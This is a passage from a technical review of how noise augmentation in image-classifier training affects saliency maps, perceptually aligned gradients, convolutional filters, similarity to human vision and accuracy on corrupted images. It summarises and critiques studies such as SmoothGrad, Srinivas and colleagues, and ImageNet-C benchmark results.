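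SmoothGrad averages input gradients over noisy copies of an image. The result equals the gradient of the average score over those copies, which is the gradient of a smoothed classifier, even if nobody uses that classifier for predictions. In the one-pixel example, noise of σ = 0.01 cancels the ripple almost completely and gives a slope of 2.

Noise augmentation may not remove the ripple. At σ = 0.01, the noise gives the score a variance of 0.00045, and the ripple accounts for only 0.00005 of it, so flattening the ripple would lower the training loss only slightly. (The Jacobian penalty would give a variance of about 0.0054, based on the incorrect assumption that the slope is constant over the range of the noise.) A noise-trained classifier can therefore have a smooth average score and a grainy gradient at the clean image. To isolate the effect of noise augmentation, researchers have to examine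 that gradient without adding more noise.

### SmoothGrad's own test of noisy training

Smilkov and colleagues compared saliency maps from networks trained with and without noise, each with and without SmoothGrad. They used a small MNIST network and Inception v3, a deep network trained on ImageNet. Training with noise made the maps clearer even without SmoothGrad's averaging, and combining the two gave the clearest maps.

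This is direct but weak evidence for noise augmentation. The team judged a few example images by eye and reported neither the strength of the training noise nor its effect on accuracy. Display settings also strongly affect how such maps look. A few pixels often have far larger gradients than the rest, so a map can look almost entirely black without a cap on the values. Smilkov and colleagues set the cap at the 99th percentile. For ImageNet they also preferred absolute values, because a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one produce gradients of opposite sign.

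"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" recommends noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values. Averaging the gradients over more than 50 noisy copies of an image made little further visible difference. The method helped most with objects on a uniform background, but the researchers did not know why.

### Following the gradient to a new image

Kaur and colleagues used gradients to change images rather than to draw saliency maps. They started with a photograph, chose a different class and repeatedly changed the pixels in the direction that raised that class's score. With an ordinary network, this adds what looks like noise. If the image comes to resemble the chosen class, researchers say that the network has perceptually aligned gradients. Earlier work had found such gradients in adversarially trained networks, which learn from images altered to cause as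 much error as possible. Kaur and colleagues wanted to know whether randomised smoothing produces them too.

They used a ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, trained on ImageNet with Gaussian noise augmentation. At each of 300 steps, they averaged the gradient over 20 noisy copies of the current image. They limited the total change to a length of 40, which is about 0.1 per colour value for a standard 224 by 224 pixel image. The results resembled the chosen classes, but images generated from a random start often lacked overall coherence. For example, a synthetic solar dish consisted of several overlapping dishes.

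The main experiments used noise with σ = 0.5, and a further comparison used 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. Strong noise tended to produce a single object of the chosen class, while weak noise scattered parts of such an object over the image. Strong noise also makes a smoothed network less accurate.

The experiment does not show whether the training or the averaging was responsible. Kaur and colleagues neither followed the noise-trained network's gradients without adding noise nor applied smoothing to the ordinary network. In an appendix, they used one noisy copy per step instead of 20, and the images looked only slightly less developed, with one terrier having fewer ears, for example. But if each step used fresh noise, the full run still combined gradients from 300 noisy images, which is a kind of averaging.

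A network trained with adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier produced images about as good as those from a network trained with plain noise augmentation, so adversarial training is not necessary for perceptually aligned gradients.

### Noise on and off the data manifold

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers an explanation based on the data manifold. Most combinations of pixel values look like static, and realistic images form a thin, curved surface, the data manifold, within the space of all combinations. Small changes along this surface turn one realistic image into another, for instance by bending a stroke. Changes at right angles to it add grain or other patterns that realistic images do not contain. The paper calls these two kinds of change on-manifold and off-manifold noise, respectively.

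They split the input gradient g in the same way, into a part g_on along the surface and a part g_off at right angles to it. For weak noise u, the score changes by about g · u. White noise of standard deviation σ therefore causes a mean squared change of σ²‖g‖², and its off-manifold part alone causes σ²‖g_off‖². Dividing the second by the first gives:

share of the squared change due to off-manifold noise = ‖g_off‖²/‖g‖²

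The right-hand side is also the share of the squared gradient that lies off the manifold. In the limit of very weak noise, a classifier is therefore unaffected by off-manifold noise exactly when its gradient lies along the manifold, which is the paper's first theorem.

Noise augmentation adds noise in all directions, so it is not obvious why it should favour gradients along the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues point out that the classifier needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell the classes apart, but can lose sensitivity in other directions without fitting the training images any worse.

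Suppose that two pixels are equal in every realistic image. The weights (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) give the same score on all such images. White noise with variance σ² per pixel adds a variance of σ² to the first score but only 0.5σ² to the second, so training with noise pushes the weights toward (0.5, 0.5). The difference between the two pairs, (0.5, −0.5), is the off-manifold part of (1, 0). Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so such differences would appear as grain in the saliency map.

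The argument is exact for simple linear models but not for deep networks, for which Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge they have no rigorous proof.

### Signal and distractor

A gradient along the data manifold could still highlight the wrong parts of an image, because changing the grass behind a dog, for example, can produce a realistic photograph. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide each image into a signal, which carries information about the class, and a distractor, which is statistically independent of it. They propose that gradients look right to people if and only if the gradients lie along the signal manifold.

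Their second theorem concerns the Bayes-optimal classifier, an ideal classifier that knows the true probability of each class for every image. For class i, the gradient of the logarithm of this probability is:

∇ log p(i | x) = ∇ log p(x | i) − sum over all classes j of p(j | x) ∇ log p(x | j)

If a background pixel contributes the same amount to the gradient for every class, its contributions cancel because the class probabilities add up to 1, so the ideal classifier's gradient is zero at that pixel.

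However, the proof needs a stronger assumption than the paper's definition of a distractor. For example, two kinds of object might differ only in how dark they are and be photographed in varying light. The background alone gives information about the lighting but not the class, so it counts as a distractor. But the ideal classifier has to compare the object with the background, so its gradient with respect to the background is not zero. The theorem holds if the background adds no information about the class even when the object's appearance is known.

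The authors give ordinary MNIST as an example of a dataset with no distractor, because the whole digit is informative and the rest of the image is black. They made a version with a distractor by placing the letter "A" above or below each digit, then added noise to either the digit or the letter. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network. They did not run this test on a network trained with random noise.

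### Comparing gradients with those of a generative model

Most studies of perceptually aligned gradients rely on visual judgement, but Srinivas and colleagues measured the resemblance using a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to remove Gaussian noise from images. The difference between its denoised image and the noisy input, divided by the squared noise strength, estimates the direction in which an image becomes more probable. Researchers call this direction the score, which is unrelated to a classifier's class scores.

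The team then compared each classifier's input gradient with this direction using LPIPS, a measure of how differently a pretrained AlexNet responds to two images. They report 1 − LPIPS, so higher values mean greater similarity.

The paper lists "randomized smoothing" among its methods, but the loss in its appendix is the one used in noise augmentation, which is the classification loss on an image with fresh Gaussian noise. The team doesn't mention averaging over noisy copies when describing how they measured gradients. The experiment therefore seems to test the case Kaur and colleagues left open, where the gradients of a noise-trained network are taken without further noise.

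The team tested noise augmentation only on CIFAR-10, training ResNet-18 networks at many noise strengths with ten random starts. They did the same with adversarial training and with a direct penalty on the size of the gradient. On ImageNet and a version of it reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, they used only adversarial training.

### Weak, Bayes-aligned and excessive robustness

All three training methods gave similar curves on CIFAR-10. Srinivas and colleagues divide them into three regimes:

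- With weak robustness, the networks are accurate but still sensitive to off-manifold noise, and their gradients look grainy.
- With Bayes-aligned robustness, the networks have become less sensitive to off-manifold noise but respond to on-manifold changes about as much as before. They remain accurate, and their gradients are most similar to those of the diffusion model.
- With excessive robustness, the networks also respond less to on-manifold changes. Accuracy falls steeply, and the gradients lose their resemblance to the object.

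This implies that noise augmentation has a best strength, beyond which both accuracy and the appearance of the gradients get worse. In the digit classifiers of Pearce and colleagues, the features kept getting clearer after accuracy had started to decline, but the noise may not have been strong enough to make them less clear.

A network can count as more robust to off-manifold changes than to on-manifold ones even though most of its gradient lies off the manifold. The team used an autoencoder to estimate 128 on-manifold directions at each image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so the other 2,944 directions are off-manifold. They then compared the effects of on-manifold and off-manifold changes of equal length. If the two effects are equal, about 96% of the squared gradient still lies off the manifold, because there are so many more directions there. For half of it to lie on the manifold,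 on-manifold changes would have to affect the output nearly five times as much as off-manifold changes.

### When a recognisable gradient explains little

Srinivas and colleagues note that judging explanations by how they look has encouraged methods that produce striking maps regardless of how the model behaves.

An input gradient is safer in this respect because it is calculated from the model, and training that changes it also changes the classifier. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the connection between aligned gradients and robustness by training networks for aligned gradients directly, without any altered images. One version trained the network so that its gradient for each class pointed from the current image towards an arbitrary training image of that class. Another used targets from a diffusion model. An ordinary network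 classified none of the attacked images correctly, while the first version classified 47% correctly in one test and 14% in another, and the second reached 55% and 24%.

Part of a class score's input gradient may be unrelated to the prediction. A classifier computes its probabilities from the differences between class scores, so adding the same function h(x) to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged but adds the gradient of h to the gradient of every score. In principle, h could make the outline of a dog appear in the saliency map of a classifier whose predictions don't depend on the outline.

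This matters for the CIFAR-10 results because Srinivas and colleagues summed the gradients of all ten class scores, taken before conversion to probabilities, and predictions do not depend on the sum of the scores. They also compared the gradients of single classes with a diffusion model that takes the class into account, and found no qualitative difference. But a single class score still contains the shared part, which taking the gradient of the difference between two class scores would remove.

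Gradients are also an incomplete measure of importance because, as Smilkov and colleagues point out, an important feature can have a small gradient if it has already raised the score as far as it can. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every method of this kind depends on assumptions about what it means for a pixel to matter. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Noise augmentation may therefore improve saliency maps produced by one method but not those produced by another.

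### When averaging stops helping

Smilkov and colleagues found that noisy training and SmoothGrad work well together, but a later experiment suggests the opposite. In *Sampling Matters in Explanations*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2025) continued training an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise (σ between 0.1 and 0.3) and random changes in brightness. Explanations that average gradients over noisy copies of an image then looked worse. They interpret this as a sign that the network had learned to ignore the noise.

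That interpretation is not fully convincing. If a network ignores noise, its gradients at noisy copies should be similar to its gradient at the clean image, so averaging them should make little difference and should not spoil a good map. The brightness changes could also be the cause, since the team applied both disturbances in the same training run. The additional training was also short, at 5,000 batches of eight images, or about 3% of ImageNet. Luo and colleagues show examples of the decline but do not measure it, and they leave its analysis to future work.

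The averaging method may also matter. Their general formula averages the absolute values of the gradients, whereas SmoothGrad averages the signed values. With absolute values, fluctuations in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling.

Their alternative sets a random 70% of the pixels in each copy to zero instead of adding Gaussian noise. This resembles impulse noise, but it is applied when drawing the map rather than in training. The method scored higher than SmoothGrad on all the networks they tested. The score was the mutual information between the image and the map, which measures how much one reveals about the other. A copy of the image would get the best possible score without explaining anything about the classifier.

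### Saliency maps for noisy images

In *INNT*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2023) aimed to keep a classifier's saliency maps the same when an image becomes noisy. Their method, Interpretable Neighborhood Noise Training, combines noise augmentation with a penalty that limits how far the network's activations on a noisy image move from those on the clean one. They tested it with Gaussian noise and with "neighbourhood noise", which samples uniformly from a tiny neighbourhood around each pixel.

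The table shows their results for AD, which usually stands for the average drop in a classifier's confidence when its input is only the part of the image that the map highlights. Lower values are better.

| Network and noise | No noise in training | Noise augmentation | Noise augmentation with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, Gaussian | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| ResNet, neighbourhood | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
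| VGG16, Gaussian | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| VGG16, neighbourhood | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| AlexNet, Gaussian | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| AlexNet, neighbourhood | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

Plain noise augmentation improved the maps in all six cases, and the penalty improved them further. But the networks trained without noise have different values for the two kinds of noise, so the team evidently tested the maps on noisy images, which those networks often misclassify. On photographs of 200 bird species, the ordinary ResNet classified 82% of clean images correctly but only 32% of those with Gaussian noise. A network that cannot recognise a bird is unlikely to highlight it properly, so some of the improvement in the maps probably reflects better accuracy on noisy images.

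Gaussian noise augmentation lowered clean accuracy on the birds from 81.5% to 76.6% for ResNet and from 61.0% to 49.6% for AlexNet, but raised it from 73.8% to 76.2% for VGG16. The penalty brought ResNet back up to 78.3% and AlexNet to 57.9%. On CIFAR-10, plain Gaussian noise lowered accuracy by between one and two percentage points.

Neighbourhood noise usually reduced accuracy less than Gaussian noise, but it also seems to have been weaker. The ordinary ResNet correctly classified 47% of the bird images with neighbourhood noise and 32% with Gaussian noise. The results therefore do not show that neighbourhood noise is better at equal strength. It also appears to sample each pixel separately, so using it does not test the effect of spatially correlated noise.

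### Recent alternatives to random noise

Two studies from 2026 changed training in other ways to improve saliency maps. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) combined adversarial training with a block that blurs activations inside the network. They measured the sparsity of the maps by the Gini index, which is 0 if all pixels have equal values and close to 1 if a few pixels dominate. They measured instability as the change in a map relative to the change in the class scores, so lower values are better. ImageNette is a set of ten easy classes from ImageNet.

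| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Sparsity | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 89.9% | 0.54 | 11.03 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 79.9% | 0.74 | 13.12 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial with blur | 80.3% | 0.73 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 90.9% | 0.49 | 2.33 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.5% | 0.68 | 2.55 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial with blur | 80.8% | 0.67 | 2.54 |
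| ImageNette, ordinary | 96.3% | 0.51 | 2.74 |
| ImageNette, adversarial | 70.8% | 0.53 | 2.88 |
| ImageNette, adversarial with blur | 66.6% | 0.54 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser but less stable by this measure. The blur reversed most of the added instability on Fashion-MNIST and ImageNette but hardly any on CIFAR-10, and the ordinary networks' maps remained the most stable. When the team added Gaussian noise to the images, however, the maps of the adversarially trained networks changed less than those of the ordinary ones, and the blur reduced the change further.

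Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate maps for 20 images. On a scale from 1 to 5, their trust in the classification averaged 2.02 for ordinary networks, 3.08 after adversarial training and 3.14 with the blur. In a side-by-side comparison, 58% chose the blurred version as easiest to understand and 15% chose the ordinary one. But the more trusted networks made about twice as many errors on the two datasets in the study. The study recorded the students' impressions and did not test whether the maps helped them predict what a network would do.

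In *SaliencyDecor*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and colleagues (2026) report clearer maps without a loss of accuracy. They argue that gradients become blurred when many internal features carry the same information, so their method pushes these features to be uncorrelated. It also hides the 25% of pixels with the smallest gradients and trains the network to give the same prediction without them. Accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 94.5% to 96.2% on Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs. On MNIST it stayed at 99.4%. Decorrelating the features without the other steps reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 81.4%.

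Karkehabadi and colleagues tested the maps by removing pixels from MNIST digits, starting with the most highlighted, and recording how fast accuracy fell. Accuracy fell faster with their method than with ordinary training, which they take as a sign that the maps identify the important pixels more precisely. But the comparison is between two different networks, and the one trained with their method may depend on fewer pixels and be easier to disrupt.

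Neither study includes a classifier trained with random noise, so their results do not show whether noise augmentation would produce equally clear maps with less computation.

### Salt-and-pepper and spatially correlated noise

None of these studies trained classifiers with salt-and-pepper or Perlin noise and compared their input gradients with those from Gaussian noise. The manifold argument suggests that training with correlated noise should create much less pressure to remove the grainy part of the gradient than training with white noise. In the earlier example, two pixels are equal in every realistic image. If the noise at those pixels has a correlation of 0.9, replacing the weights (1, 0) with (0.5, 0.5) lowers the variance of the score by only 5%, compared with 50% under white noise.

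Smooth noise also resembles changes in real photographs, such as shadows. A classifier that learns to ignore it may lose some of the on-manifold sensitivity it needs to tell classes apart. Both effects would make Perlin noise a poor choice, which agrees with its last place in the comparison by Pearce and colleagues. But the calculation assumes a linear score, and none of these studies measured on-manifold and off-manifold sensitivity after training with correlated noise.

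The prediction is less clear for salt-and-pepper noise. This noise affects each pixel of a given image independently, so in the two-pixel example it favours equal weights, much as white noise does. But it also shifts the average brightness and creates isolated specks, and the manifold theorem covers only very weak noise.

A fair test would also need a neutral standard of comparison. Srinivas and colleagues used a diffusion model trained to remove Gaussian noise, so their similarity measure might favour classifiers that were also trained with Gaussian noise.

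## Filters and hidden units in convolutional networks trained with noise

Training convolutional networks with Gaussian noise makes them rely less on fine detail, and in some networks it removes high-frequency filters from the first layer. Spatially correlated noise seems to have the opposite effect. The studies mostly measured the networks' sensitivity to spatial frequencies or their similarity to human vision, so they don't show that hidden units become easier to interpret.

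### How a filter responds to spatial frequencies

A convolutional filter is a small grid of weights, often 3 by 3 or 5 by 5. The network places it over one part of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it, adds the products and repeats this at every position. A person can view a first-layer filter as a tiny colour picture. Later filters combine many channels from the previous layer, so their weights don't form a picture.

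A filter's frequency response is how strongly it responds to waves of each spatial frequency and orientation. Aghdam, Heravi and Puig (2017), in *Studying Stability of Different Convolutional Neural Networks Against Additive Noise*, illustrate it with two standard edge detectors, the Sobel and Prewitt filters. Both subtract the pixels on the left from those on the right over three rows, but the Sobel filter weights the rows 1, 2 and 1, while the Prewitt filter weights them equally. At the highest vertical frequency, the contrast reverses from each row to the next. The Sobel filter blocks this frequency because its weights cancel (1 − 2 + 1 = 0), whereas the Prewitt weights leave 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, a third of the response to identical rows.

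For a straight vertical edge in white noise, the Prewitt filter has a signal-to-noise ratio about 6% higher than the Sobel filter, although Aghdam and colleagues conclude that Sobel tolerates noise better. Prewitt passes more of the highest frequency, but white noise has equal power at all frequencies, so the output noise depends on the filter's whole frequency response. If the input noise has a standard deviation of σ, the output noise has a standard deviation of 3.46σ for Sobel and 2.45σ for Prewitt, while an edge with a contrast of 1 produces outputs of 4 and 3.

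### First-layer filters after training with Gaussian noise

The team retrained four networks with noise. Two classify CIFAR-10 images and differ in their loss function, and the other two, called IRCV and IDSIA, classify German traffic signs. The team made ten noisy copies of each training image, using Gaussian noise with σ = 1, 5, 10 and 20 on the 0-to-255 scale (0.004 to 0.08 on the 0-to-1 scale), and then continued training the networks on the enlarged dataset.

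| Network | Clean accuracy, before and after | Accuracy at σ = 40, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy loss | 78.6%, 76.6% | 42.4%, 83.7% |
| CIFAR-10, hinge loss | 79.8%, 78.2% | 30.1%, 85.0% |
| IRCV | 99.0%, 99.3% | 81.4%, 87.2% |
| IDSIA | 98.8%, 98.6% | 81.6%, 87.0% |

The last column covers only test images that the network classified correctly without noise, so its values can exceed clean accuracy. The CIFAR-10 networks lost about two percentage points of accuracy on clean images, far less than the AlexNet that Bricken and colleagues trained with much stronger noise did.

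To find out how the filters had changed, Aghdam and colleagues averaged the frequency responses of the first layer. After training with noise, the average covered a narrower range of frequencies. They show this in coloured plots but give no measure of the width, and they don't mention a control network with the same amount of extra training on clean images.

An average also gives little information about individual filters. Blobs and broad stripes can both produce a narrow average, and a set of precise edge detectors tuned to many different frequencies produces a wide one. The result shows that the layer as a whole passes fewer frequencies, but it doesn't show that each filter has become easier to recognise.

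*Analyzing Stability of Convolutional Neural Networks in the Frequency Domain* (2015), an earlier account of the same analysis, describes training with all the fully connected layers after the last convolutional layer frozen, so that only the convolutional filters could adapt. Accuracy on noisy images still rose considerably, so the improvement did not require the final layers to learn new boundaries between the classes.

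*Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* reports a similar change in larger networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The researchers also measured how much the first layer's output changed in their single-frequency tests. After training with Gaussian noise on the whole image, the first layer was less sensitive to high frequencies and lacked high-frequency filters. They deliberately used strong noise for this comparison, drawing σ at random between 0 and 1 for each image.

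Networks trained with noise in only one randomly placed square of each image kept their high-frequency filters, but their predictions were still relatively insensitive to high-frequency disturbances. They did about as well as ordinary networks on images with the low frequencies removed, while networks trained with noise on the whole image did much worse. A network can therefore become more robust without developing smoother-looking filters, and smoother filters may mean that a network has lost useful detail.

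*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* supports this account with tests on CIFAR-10. The researchers filtered Gaussian noise to keep only low or high frequencies, then scaled the results to the same total size. The network trained with Gaussian noise coped better than the ordinary network with high-frequency noise but worse with low-frequency noise. They interpret this as a sign that the noise-trained network is biased towards low-frequency information.

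### Training with Gaussian and phase-scrambled noise

Jang and colleagues trained networks with both white and spatially correlated noise. They mainly used VGG-19, which has 16 convolutional and three fully connected layers, pretrained to classify ImageNet. They trained it for 20 more epochs on 20,800 greyscale photographs of 16 kinds of animals, vehicles and household objects. The spatially correlated noise, which looks like clouds, was phase-scrambled noise with the average spectrum of the test photographs.

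They mixed the image and the noise according to the formula:

noisy image = w × image + (1 − w) × noise

A lower w means less image and more noise. The Gaussian noise was centred on mid-grey, with a standard deviation of a sixth of the pixel range. Ignoring clipping, w = 0.2 is equivalent to adding noise with a standard deviation of about 0.67 of the pixel range to the original image, then reducing the contrast to a fifth. The team trained the main network on both kinds of noise, with w between 0.2 and 0.99. They also included clean images, because training at a single noise level had reduced accuracy on them.

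For each layer, Jang and colleagues found the value of w at which the response to a noisy image had a correlation of 0.5 with the response to the clean one. A lower value means the layer is more robust. In the ordinary network, this value rose slightly from layer to layer for both Gaussian and phase-scrambled noise, so later layers amplified the effect of the noise. In the noise-trained network, it fell by an average of 0.017 per layer for Gaussian noise but only 0.002 for phase-scrambled noise.

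Much of this difference probably arises because later units combine information from larger areas, which cancels independent disturbances better than correlated ones.

Jang and colleagues also trained separate networks on each type of noise and tested them on filtered photographs. Training with phase-scrambled noise improved recognition of photographs with only high frequencies but somewhat reduced it for those with only low frequencies. Gaussian noise shifted networks towards low frequencies in the studies above, so the two types of noise seem to push features in opposite directions. This agrees with the penalty in the training loss, which discourages sensitivity to the frequencies where the noise is strongest. But the team did not match the two types of noise in power or local contrast, so the size of each effect depends partly on the chosen strengths.

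Unlike Aghdam and colleagues, they found almost no change in the first layer. The weights changed in layers 2 to 17, and the noise-trained network became noticeably more robust only from the fourth layer on. The first layer may have changed so little because VGG-19's first filters cover only 3 by 3 pixels, which limits how much their frequency response can narrow.

Jang and colleagues may also have missed some changes in the weights. They measured weight change with canonical correlation, which compares the patterns that weighted mixtures of two sets of filters can form. VGG-19 has 64 first-layer filters with 27 weights each, and mixtures of so many filters can normally form every possible pattern. Depending on how they set up the calculation, it could therefore have shown no change even if individual filters had changed. However, the first few layers were also about as sensitive to noise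 as before, which suggests that any changes there were small.

### Comparison with human vision

Before the noise training, Jang and colleagues tested 20 people and eight standard networks on the 16 kinds of objects. People reached 50% accuracy at w = 0.255 with Gaussian noise and 0.315 with phase-scrambled noise. The networks needed clearer images to reach 50%, at w = 0.535 with Gaussian noise and 0.446 with phase-scrambled noise. After training on both kinds of noise, VGG-19 outperformed every person in the test and, like the people, did better with Gaussian noise than with phase-scrambled noise.

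In another experiment, 20 people watched each of 800 objects emerge slowly from Gaussian noise and stopped the display when they recognised it. The clarity they needed for each image correlated at 0.24 with the clarity the ordinary network needed, and at 0.53 with the clarity the noise-trained network needed. Two halves of the human group correlated at 0.94, so even the noise-trained network reproduced only part of the human pattern.

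Participants also marked the parts of each image that helped them recognise the object. The researchers compared these parts with relevance maps, which divide a network's class score among the pixels. In heavy noise, only the noise-trained network's maps reliably matched the parts people had marked. On clear images (w of at least 0.8), both networks' maps matched them well, so noise training gave no obvious advantage on the images that matter most for explaining a classifier of clean photographs.

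Jang and colleagues then recorded brain activity in 11 people and analysed data from eight of them. The participants saw 16 pictures, each without noise, with Gaussian noise and with phase-scrambled noise. For every pair of images, the researchers calculated how similar the brain responses were and how similar each network layer's responses were, then compared the two sets of similarities. From the fourth convolutional layer onwards, the noise-trained network matched the brain better than the ordinary one did.

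Two-thirds of these images were noisy, and the analysis combined all three conditions. A better match could therefore arise largely because people and the noise-trained network can both still recognise the noisy objects. *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, a later study of networks trained on blurred images, also gives separate comparisons for clear objects and each kind of noise, which avoids this problem.

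Similarity to human vision is only indirect evidence of interpretability. The same images can be difficult for a network and for people even if nobody can say what any of the network's hidden units respond to. A unit's resemblance to brain activity doesn't explain the unit either, because the brain's responses to objects also need explaining. The comparison also can't be used to rank the two types of noise, because the network was trained on both.

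Thompson (2021), in *Noise increases the correspondence between artificial and human vision*, adds that several researchers have questioned whether methods for producing relevance maps, including the one used here, are valid. She thinks the overlap with the human regions may be indirect evidence that the maps are relevant to human perception.

A more direct test is whether people can recognise images generated from a network's internal responses. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* applies this test to images that produce nearly the same responses in a network layer as a natural image does. Adversarial training made these images easier for people to recognise. The test covers a whole layer, so it doesn't identify what a single unit does.

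### Gaussian noise in the background

Feature visualisation is another way to see what a network has learned. It starts with an arbitrary image and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to increase the output of a chosen unit. In *Targeted Background Removal Creates Interpretable Feature Visualizations*, Nielsen, Grundeland and colleagues (2023) applied it to the output units for whole classes, not to hidden units, and judged the resulting images by eye.

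The researchers trained four copies of ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with 20 object classes and outlines of the objects. The outlines let them replace the background without changing the object. They validated all four networks on the same set of ordinary photographs.

| Background in training | Validation accuracy | Appearance of the visualisations |
|---|---|---|
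| Original | 94.8% | Mostly noise |
| Black | 83.6% | Recognisable parts, such as cats' ears and eyes |
| Gaussian noise | 79.0% | Some sharper edges, but no recognisable cats |
| Half black, half original | 88.8% | Recognisable objects with some surroundings |

With noise backgrounds, the visualisation for television monitors contained only high-frequency noise that resembled the training backgrounds. In their results, Nielsen and colleagues call the noise condition "only a small improvement", but in their conclusion they call it "much more interpretable" than ordinary training. Their description of the images supports the more cautious wording. They also conclude that the changes improved accuracy, but it improved only on the training images and fell by 6 to 16 percentage points on the validation images.

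This experiment differs from noise augmentation because the noise replaces the background and leaves the object unchanged. Black and noisy backgrounds both remove the object's surroundings, but black backgrounds gave better visualisations, which suggests that removing the surroundings helped and the noise did not. The researchers also prepared the backgrounds before training, so the network could have memorised the noise if each photograph kept the same noise throughout.

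### Shape preference and recent work

If Gaussian noise makes a network ignore fine texture, the network might rely more on shape, as people tend to do. The usual test uses images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Shape preference is the fraction of answers that match the shape, counting only answers that match either the shape or the texture.

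*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows why this score can mislead. A network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. A noise-trained network could therefore seem to prefer shape only because it had become worse at recognising texture. The test images are also unclear, since people identified only 78% of the shapes and 42% of the textures.

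Kim and colleagues made a new test with separate shape and texture images. People scored 99% on the shape images and 87% on the texture images. Kim and colleagues then used the new test and the old one to compare 32 versions of ResNet-50 trained with different methods. Adversarial training significantly increased shape preference on the old test but not on the new one, while methods that distort texture increased it on both. None of the 32 methods was plain noise augmentation.

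A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that compares how Gaussian, impulse and spatially correlated noise affect hidden units, sparse autoencoder features or shape preference. This is true of both convolutional networks and vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information from all of them. For photographs, the closest comparison is still by Jang and colleagues, who did not train with impulse noise and analysed whole layers instead of individual units.

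## Accuracy on clean images, trained noise and other corruptions

Noise augmentation usually makes a classifier much more accurate on images with the same kind of noise. On clean images, the change in accuracy ranges from a slight gain to a loss of a few percentage points, although very strong noise can lower it far more, as in the AlexNet experiment by Bricken and colleagues. The effect on other corruptions varies most. In some experiments, training with Gaussian noise also improved accuracy on blurred and compressed images, but in another, training with one kind of noise gave almost no protection against a similar kind.

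Researchers therefore need each network's accuracy on clean images, on the noise used in training, and on corruptions absent from training. Averaging these results can hide a drop in accuracy. If a network gains 30 percentage points on Gaussian noise and loses 10 on fog, its average accuracy on the two rises by 10 points.

### ImageNet-C and mean corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich published a benchmark for corrupted photographs, ImageNet-C, in 2019. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, used it to test networks trained with noise. It applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation photographs, each at five severities:

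- noise: Gaussian, shot (which is stronger in bright areas) and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

CIFAR-10-C and MNIST-C do much the same for smaller images.

Some papers report the average accuracy over all corruptions, and others report the mean corruption error (mCE). To calculate it, researchers first compare the network's errors on each corruption with those of AlexNet:

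corruption error = (sum of the network's error rates at the five severities) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates at the same severities)

The mCE is the average of the 15 results, usually multiplied by 100, and lower values are better. For example, an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassifies 70.7% of the images with Gaussian noise and AlexNet misclassifies 88.6%, so the ResNet-50's corruption error for Gaussian noise is 80. Its mCE is 77.

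Dividing by AlexNet's errors gives some corruptions more weight than others. A gain of one percentage point in accuracy lowers the corruption error by 1.1 points for Gaussian noise but by 1.8 points for brightness, because AlexNet makes fewer errors on brightness.

Three of the 15 corruptions are kinds of noise, so training with noise prepares a network for a fifth of the test. Average accuracy on the other 12 is a better measure of how well it handles unfamiliar corruptions.

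### One classifier for each noise

Nazaré and colleagues used 21 versions of each of three datasets: the original, ten with Gaussian or salt-and-pepper noise at five strengths each, and those ten after denoising. They trained a separate classifier on each version and tested it on all 21. The table gives some results for CIFAR-10 and SVHN (house numbers), with σ on the 0-to-255 scale.

| Training images | CIFAR-10, same version | CIFAR-10, all versions | SVHN, same version | SVHN, all versions |
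|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 81.9% | 43.5% | 94.4% | 68.2% |
| Gaussian, σ = 10 | 80.1% | 45.0% | 94.2% | 71.9% |
| Gaussian, σ = 40 | 69.9% | 51.8% | 88.5% | 75.6% |
| Salt-and-pepper, p = 0.1 | 72.3% | 56.8% | 93.1% | 83.0% |
| Salt-and-pepper, p = 0.2 | 69.0% | 56.9% | 91.9% | 83.4% |
| Salt-and-pepper, p = 0.5 | 54.0% | 33.2% | 88.9% | 80.0% |

Noise made the task harder even for networks trained on it, but most of these networks did better than the clean-trained one over the whole range of test images. An exception was the CIFAR-10 network trained with p = 0.5, which did worse over the 21 versions than the one trained without noise. Heavy noise in training can therefore lower accuracy without making a network more robust.

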